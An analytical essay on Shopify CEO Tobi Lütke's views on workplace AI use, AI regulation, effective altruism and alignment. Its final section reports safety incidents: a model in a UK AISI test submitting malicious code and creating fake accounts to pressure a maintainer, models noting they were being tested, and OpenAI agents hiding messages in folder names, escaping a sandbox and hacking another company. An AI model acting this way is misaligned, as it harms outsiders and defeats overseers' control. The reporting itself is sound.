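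The problem extends beyond Shopify. Osmonbekov cites a survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 52.7 percent admitted sending colleagues polished but useless AI output. Only 38 percent said they had received any, so much of it may go unnoticed. Recipients spent an average of 3.4 hours a month fixing it. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, points to rising demand on a freelance marketplace for cleaning up AI output.

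In the survey, sending such output was more common where employers encouraged AI use. That counts somewhat against the memo, but less than it may seem to, because people who use AI more will send more of everything they make with it, good and bad. The result doesn't show that encouragement makes them careless.

The stronger case against the memo is that Lütke pressed employees to use AI but did not require them to check the output. Shopify also gives staff unlimited tokens, according to Podcast Digest, and River can turn one sentence in Slack into a pull request, which a colleague must still spend time reviewing. An employee who passes on work without reading it saves an hour but makes someone else spend an hour on it, and the memo gave employees no incentive to avoid doing this.

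Employees share the blame, since nobody should need a memo to know to read what they send. Shopify has published no count of slop grenades, so the complaint could concern a few careless people or most of the company. The memo's expectation looks more incomplete than wrong, since employees can use AI by default and still read the result before passing it on.

Lütke hasn't withdrawn the expectation. In the same interview, he called using AI reflexively and well one of the most important skills people can build. To avoid slop grenades, he said, anyone who writes with a model should use it to make the point simply, not to expand it into a long message. That should work for email, because a sender can quickly check three sentences. It helps less with code, because even a short change can be wrong, and the person who asked for it has to read it before a colleague does.

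## His case against AI regulation and effective altruism

### The voluntary code

Lütke publicly opposed AI regulation well before the memo. On 27 September 2023, at a conference in Montreal, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Signers committed to safety measures, testing and disclosures (Hemmadi, 2023, *Champagne on Canada’s role in global AI policymaking, and Shopify CEO’s snub*). The first to sign included the AI companies Cohere, Coveo and Ada, and the older technology firms OpenText and BlackBerry. Champagne meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed Bill C-27, whose Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would bind every company.

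Lütke refused to support it that same morning. BetaKit's *AI regulation is coming but Tobi Lütke is not “EFRAID”* quotes his post on X: "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders." He added that other countries could regulate while Canada took "the more courageous path" and invited people to come and build there.

He also called the code "another case of EFRAID", an acronym, pronounced like "afraid", that Yann LeCun had used when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Hemmadi read it out to the minister as "existential fatalistic risk from AI delusion disease". The acronym mocks people who fear an AI catastrophe but gives no reason to think they are wrong.

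The label also fits the code only in part. Champagne defended the code mainly as a way to give consumers confidence, and a company has good reason to test a chatbot before release even if nobody there is thinking about human extinction. But he also wanted citizens to know that the government had heard the concerns of leading experts. One of them, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, stood with the signers at the ceremony. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reported that by late November Champagne was telling The Logic that at Britain's AI Safety Summit "everyone acknowledged" AI's potential existential risk.

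Champagne told Hemmadi that he liked Lütke, but his job was to protect the public interest. "We need to build trust to allow for innovation," he said. He expected signers to have an advantage over their competitors. Julien Billot told BetaKit, "I don’t know of a game you can play without referees." Billot runs Scale AI, a Canadian government-backed investment group unrelated to the American data company of the same name.

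Champagne's argument has not held up well for everyday uses. The rapid growth in Sidekick's use shows that merchants took up AI quickly without a Canadian AI law to reassure them. Trust may matter more in a hospital, where a mistake does more harm than a badly worded product page.

Billot's reply slightly misses Lütke's point, because Lütke had objected to adding more referees, not to having any. Lütke later said in a May 2026 interview with 20VC, quoted by Podcast Digest, that government should define games that make society thrive as a side effect and "then completely get out of the game". But someone still has to notice when players break the rules. In ordinary commerce, customers do much of this by taking their money elsewhere, but people harmed by a product they never bought can't do that.

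Accepting Lütke's invitation to "come build here" would also help companies less than it seems. A Canadian company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules wherever its programmers work, so lighter rules in Canada remove only part of the burden.

More companies joined the code later, including IBM and CGI that December. Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI. The code, a stopgap meant to prepare for the bill, remained in place, and Canada ended up closer to Lütke's position than to Champagne's.

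### Shopify's six principles

On 1 June 2026 Shopify set out its own position in *AI unlocks future-proof entrepreneurs. Bad regulation crushes them* (2026). It is company policy and was published without Lütke's name, but it closely resembles what he wrote in 2023. Hemmadi (2026) also noted in *Shopify asks governments not to pass new laws to govern AI* that it resembles the position of American technology giants, which have fought state AI laws with some success.

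Shopify asks governments to do six things:

1. Clarify existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI.
2. Match rules to the risk of each use, and not to the tool.
3. Give a safe harbor, or protection from lawsuits, to people who build with AI in good faith.
4. Support open technical standards.
5. Stop adding national and regional rules that don't fit together.
6. Keep rules predictable enough for skilled people to work from anywhere.

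Alexandra Clark, Shopify's vice-president of public affairs, reduced this to one question for every proposed AI law: "does it make it easier or harder to start a business?" That question covers the burden on founders but not the harm a law might prevent. Judged by it alone, kitchen inspections are a mistake because they make it harder to open a restaurant, even though they help protect customers from food poisoning.

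Shopify's main premise is that compliance is a fixed cost, which burdens the smallest firms most. The arithmetic supports this. A $20,000 annual audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a shop with $200,000 in annual sales, while Shopify takes in $20,000 in about a minute. But legislators can exempt small firms. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing impact assessments, under certain conditions.

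Shopify's example also doesn't support its conclusion. Shopify describes laws that require businesses using AI "to make certain decisions" to assess the risks and notify customers, and warns that they might deter a solo founder who wants AI only for basic tasks. But a basic task such as writing a product description is unlikely to count as one of those decisions, so the founder may need clearer information about the law more than a change to it.

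Shopify cites three US figures to show how worried small businesses are: 65 percent worry about AI compliance costs, 77 percent say limits on AI would hurt their growth, and 95 percent expect difficulties in complying. Shopify names no survey, so readers can't check who answered or what they were asked. It adds that the first figure is "up 27% in a year", which means a rise from about 51 percent if it meant percent, or from 38 percent if it meant percentage points. A fear of costs is weak evidence of what the costs are, especially when some of the laws are only proposals.

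The claim that existing laws cover most harms is stronger. Fraud is illegal even if a model wrote the email, and Shopify accepts "targeted updates" where gaps appear. But a safe harbor for AI developers would require a new legal rule about AI, so Shopify objects more to new burdens than to new law. Existing laws also tend to work after the harm, when a victim complains or sues. That is adequate for a misleading advertisement but much less so for irreversible damage.

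In *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, makes the opposite case, that good regulation helps markets work. She doesn't address Lütke or Shopify. Because restaurants are regulated, diners will eat at places they don't know without inspecting the kitchen. A new restaurant arguably gains more from this than a famous one, which has a reputation to rely on, but Shopify's argument doesn't consider this benefit to small firms.

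Hadfield concedes much of Shopify's complaint, warning that layers of process and impact assessments can raise the cost of AI "without really making AI safer". She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, developed an alternative in which private firms compete to provide regulation. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license the firms to check that AI systems stay within that limit. A business that bought their services could receive a safe harbor.

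Both Hadfield and Shopify therefore want safe harbors, but on different terms. Shopify would protect builders who take care, disclose problems honestly and follow established standards, while Hadfield would have a licensed private regulator check them. Her plan also has a weakness, because private regulators may be lenient to win clients. Credit rating agencies, paid by the banks whose securities they rated, gave high ratings to bad mortgage debt before 2008. The plan would work only if the government supervised the private regulators.

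Shopify's best argument is its complaint about a patchwork of rules. Its merchants often sell across borders, and most have no lawyer to read even two sets of AI rules. But its figure of more than 1,100 state AI bills in 2025 overstates the problem, because it counts bills introduced, and most bills never become law. The remedy is also doubtful, because states and provinces have more reason to write their own AI laws if the national government doesn't write one, and one national law could replace many local ones.

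All six principles are written with businesses like Shopify's merchants in mind. Shopify does not mention catastrophic risk from the most capable models, and its second principle would be hard to apply to that risk. If a model can break into computer systems, the danger comes from that ability and exists while the developer is still testing the model, before any customer uses it.

European law treats such models separately. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Shopify, however, says the EU is already retreating from the Act, citing the proposed AI Omnibus.

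### Chinese models and data centers

In the 20VC interview, Lütke added his own argument that if governments restrict young people's use of AI, children will download Chinese models instead, and "you will never get another high-school essay about Tiananmen Square". The worry about content is reasonable, because developers in China have to comply with state censorship. Governments also cannot easily stop people from running a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download.

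The argument works against a ban on use by teenagers, although most of them would find it easier to use an app than to install a model. It is weak against rules that require developers to test their models, because those rules wouldn't take anything away from a student. Chinese models can also be attractive without regulation. American companies are adopting them because they cost little, work well and are easy to customize, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

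He has also dismissed local opposition to AI infrastructure. On 5 August 2026 he wrote on X that Canada needs "a lot more data centers", that they suit its strengths in technology and energy, and that "the backlash is nonsensical". In the replies that Daily Hive (2026) collected, one user complained of higher power bills, water use, noise, few permanent jobs and profits flowing abroad. Another listed short-term jobs and tax revenue among the benefits but thought the opposition had merit. A supporter recommended Newfoundland and Labrador for its cold weather and energy.

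Local governments were divided too. Mississauga, Ontario, had approved a one-year moratorium the week before, while Hamilton voted against one. In January, Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, had rejected a proposed data center on 141 hectares of farmland, saying it would threaten the environment and bring little economic benefit.

The electricity figures make "nonsensical" hard to defend. Meta's planned one-gigawatt data center near Edmonton would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full power, roughly as much as 790,000 Canadian homes by Daily Hive's conversion. A province with spare power may still be right to approve such a project, particularly if the owner pays for the new supply. But it is reasonable for residents to ask who will pay, and Lütke doesn't answer that question in his post.

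### Effective altruism and the firing at OpenAI

Effective altruists at first mostly asked which charities do the most good, and many worked on health in poor countries. Much of the movement later turned to AI under the influence of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect distant generations. If AI ended humanity, longtermists would count the losses as including everyone who would otherwise have lived, so they consider even a small reduction in that risk very valuable.

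Brownell reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given money to both organizations behind the best-known 2023 open letters on AI risk. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism.

Effective altruism came under heavy attack after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned within days. Two of the directors involved, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to organizations that effective altruists ran or funded, though OpenAI denied that any director was an effective altruist. *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* (Brownell, 2023), published on 23 November, listed Lütke, Coinbase's Brian Armstrong and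 the journalist Kara Swisher among those who had criticized the philosophy since the firing, but did not quote Lütke.

On 19 November, Siebe Rozendal, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, linked to one of Lütke's posts in the thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023). He complained that some of the forum's comments were circulating on Twitter "with some banal commentary". In those comments, members had pointed out the ties between OpenAI's directors and effective altruism, and warned that Silicon Valley might turn hostile to the movement.

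Many critics assumed that the directors had fired Altman out of fear of AI. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said he had checked before taking the job. In a statement that a member quoted in the same thread, he said the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had some reason to defend the people who had just hired him, but his account weakens the case for treating the affair as proof of what effective altruism does to a company.

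Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell that it was "entirely valid to question the motives of people". He described most of the effective altruists he had met as "well-meaning nerds". He had received grants of $87,000 and $17,000 from a fund linked to the movement. Such funding helps explain why a worry spreads, but it is weak evidence of whether the worry is justified. Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist.

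Some serious scientists also doubt the warnings of catastrophe. Richard Sutton, another pioneer of AI, read several of the main books making the case and told Brownell, "I do not see an argument." He found their scenarios implausible, which is a better objection than a complaint about who paid for the campaign.

Lütke's remarks on charity in the May 2026 interview were about giving in general, not AI risk. He said that the world has too many charity dollars and that giving isn't virtuous "unless it causes the right things". Effective altruists would agree with the second point, since their movement began with judging gifts by their results. They would disagree with his reason for preferring business, which is that markets correct failing companies while nothing comparable corrects failing charities.

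### Agents that cheat, and who answers for them

Much of the argument about dangerous AI was hypothetical when Lütke called the voluntary code a case of EFRAID, but by 2026 there were incidents to examine. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person.

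The institute ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and reported no resulting harm. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behavior harder to interpret. These results show that a capable model can harm strangers in pursuit of a task, though not that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is therefore no longer reasonable to call concern about such behavior a delusion.

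The evaluation group METR gave Lütke some support that month in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than their safeguards or alignment training, so the finding will become less reassuring as the models improve.

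Lütke now takes part of the problem seriously. In the September 2026 interview with Farnam Street, he described a security test in which OpenAI's agents faced a task that a mistake had made impossible. As he told it, they left messages for each other in folder names, broke out of their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), and hacked another company to get the results. He called it "kind of a watershed moment" and "a real scenario that we have to figure out how to handle".

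Lütke explained the OpenAI incident as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which describes the problems that arise when metrics become objectives. Shopify had seen a harmless version when it trained Sidekick. Lütke also said the OpenAI incident had no victims, although agents had hacked an outside company.

He concluded that humans must stay in the loop because machines can't take responsibility. He said he would let an AI run Shopify if it were better at the job, but nobody would have recourse against it, since AIs "can't go to jail for doing something wrong". This is a good argument against leaving a machine in charge, but it helps less when humans are in charge and an AI agent does something none of them wanted. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who break in on purpose, so perhaps nobody has committed a crime, though a company may have to pay damages.

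In the same interview, Lütke admitted that he had been "quite dismissive" of worries about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He blamed this on the "hysteria" of those who raised them, particularly their talk of an instant takeoff, in which AI passes human intelligence and kills everyone within seconds. As he said, such a scenario would need to overcome physical limits. But the agents at OpenAI got out of their sandbox without a takeoff, so the problem he had just described remains even if that scenario is implausible. He acknowledged that there had been "more measured people" in the field.

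Lütke considers superintelligence "not that big of a deal" because he thinks people already live with it. Toronto's residents collectively know far more than any one of them, and he can call a plumber for a problem he couldn't fix himself. He said people make this work by creating systems to govern it, including the police.

The comparison has a gap, which Lütke's own remark about jail points to. City residents mostly obey the law partly because the police can arrest them, and no resident is much more capable than all the others. An AI system can't go to jail, and a superintelligent one would by definition be more capable than the people checking on it. Toronto is evidence that humans can govern other humans, but to extend that to machines, Lütke would need to explain what replaces the threat of punishment.

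Lütke's view of the danger from AI has changed more than his view of how to address it. In 2023 he mocked the fear, and by 2026 he was describing a case that he thinks people must learn to handle. Yet he proposed human oversight without mentioning a regulator, three months after Shopify had asked governments not to pass new AI laws and objected to mandatory audits and approvals before release. He most likely trusts companies to supply the oversight, backed by existing law. He compared the OpenAI agents to Enron, the energy company whose managers did whatever raised the share price, and noted that people there went to jail. Public prosecutors brought those cases after Enron's own managers had failed to stop the fraud.
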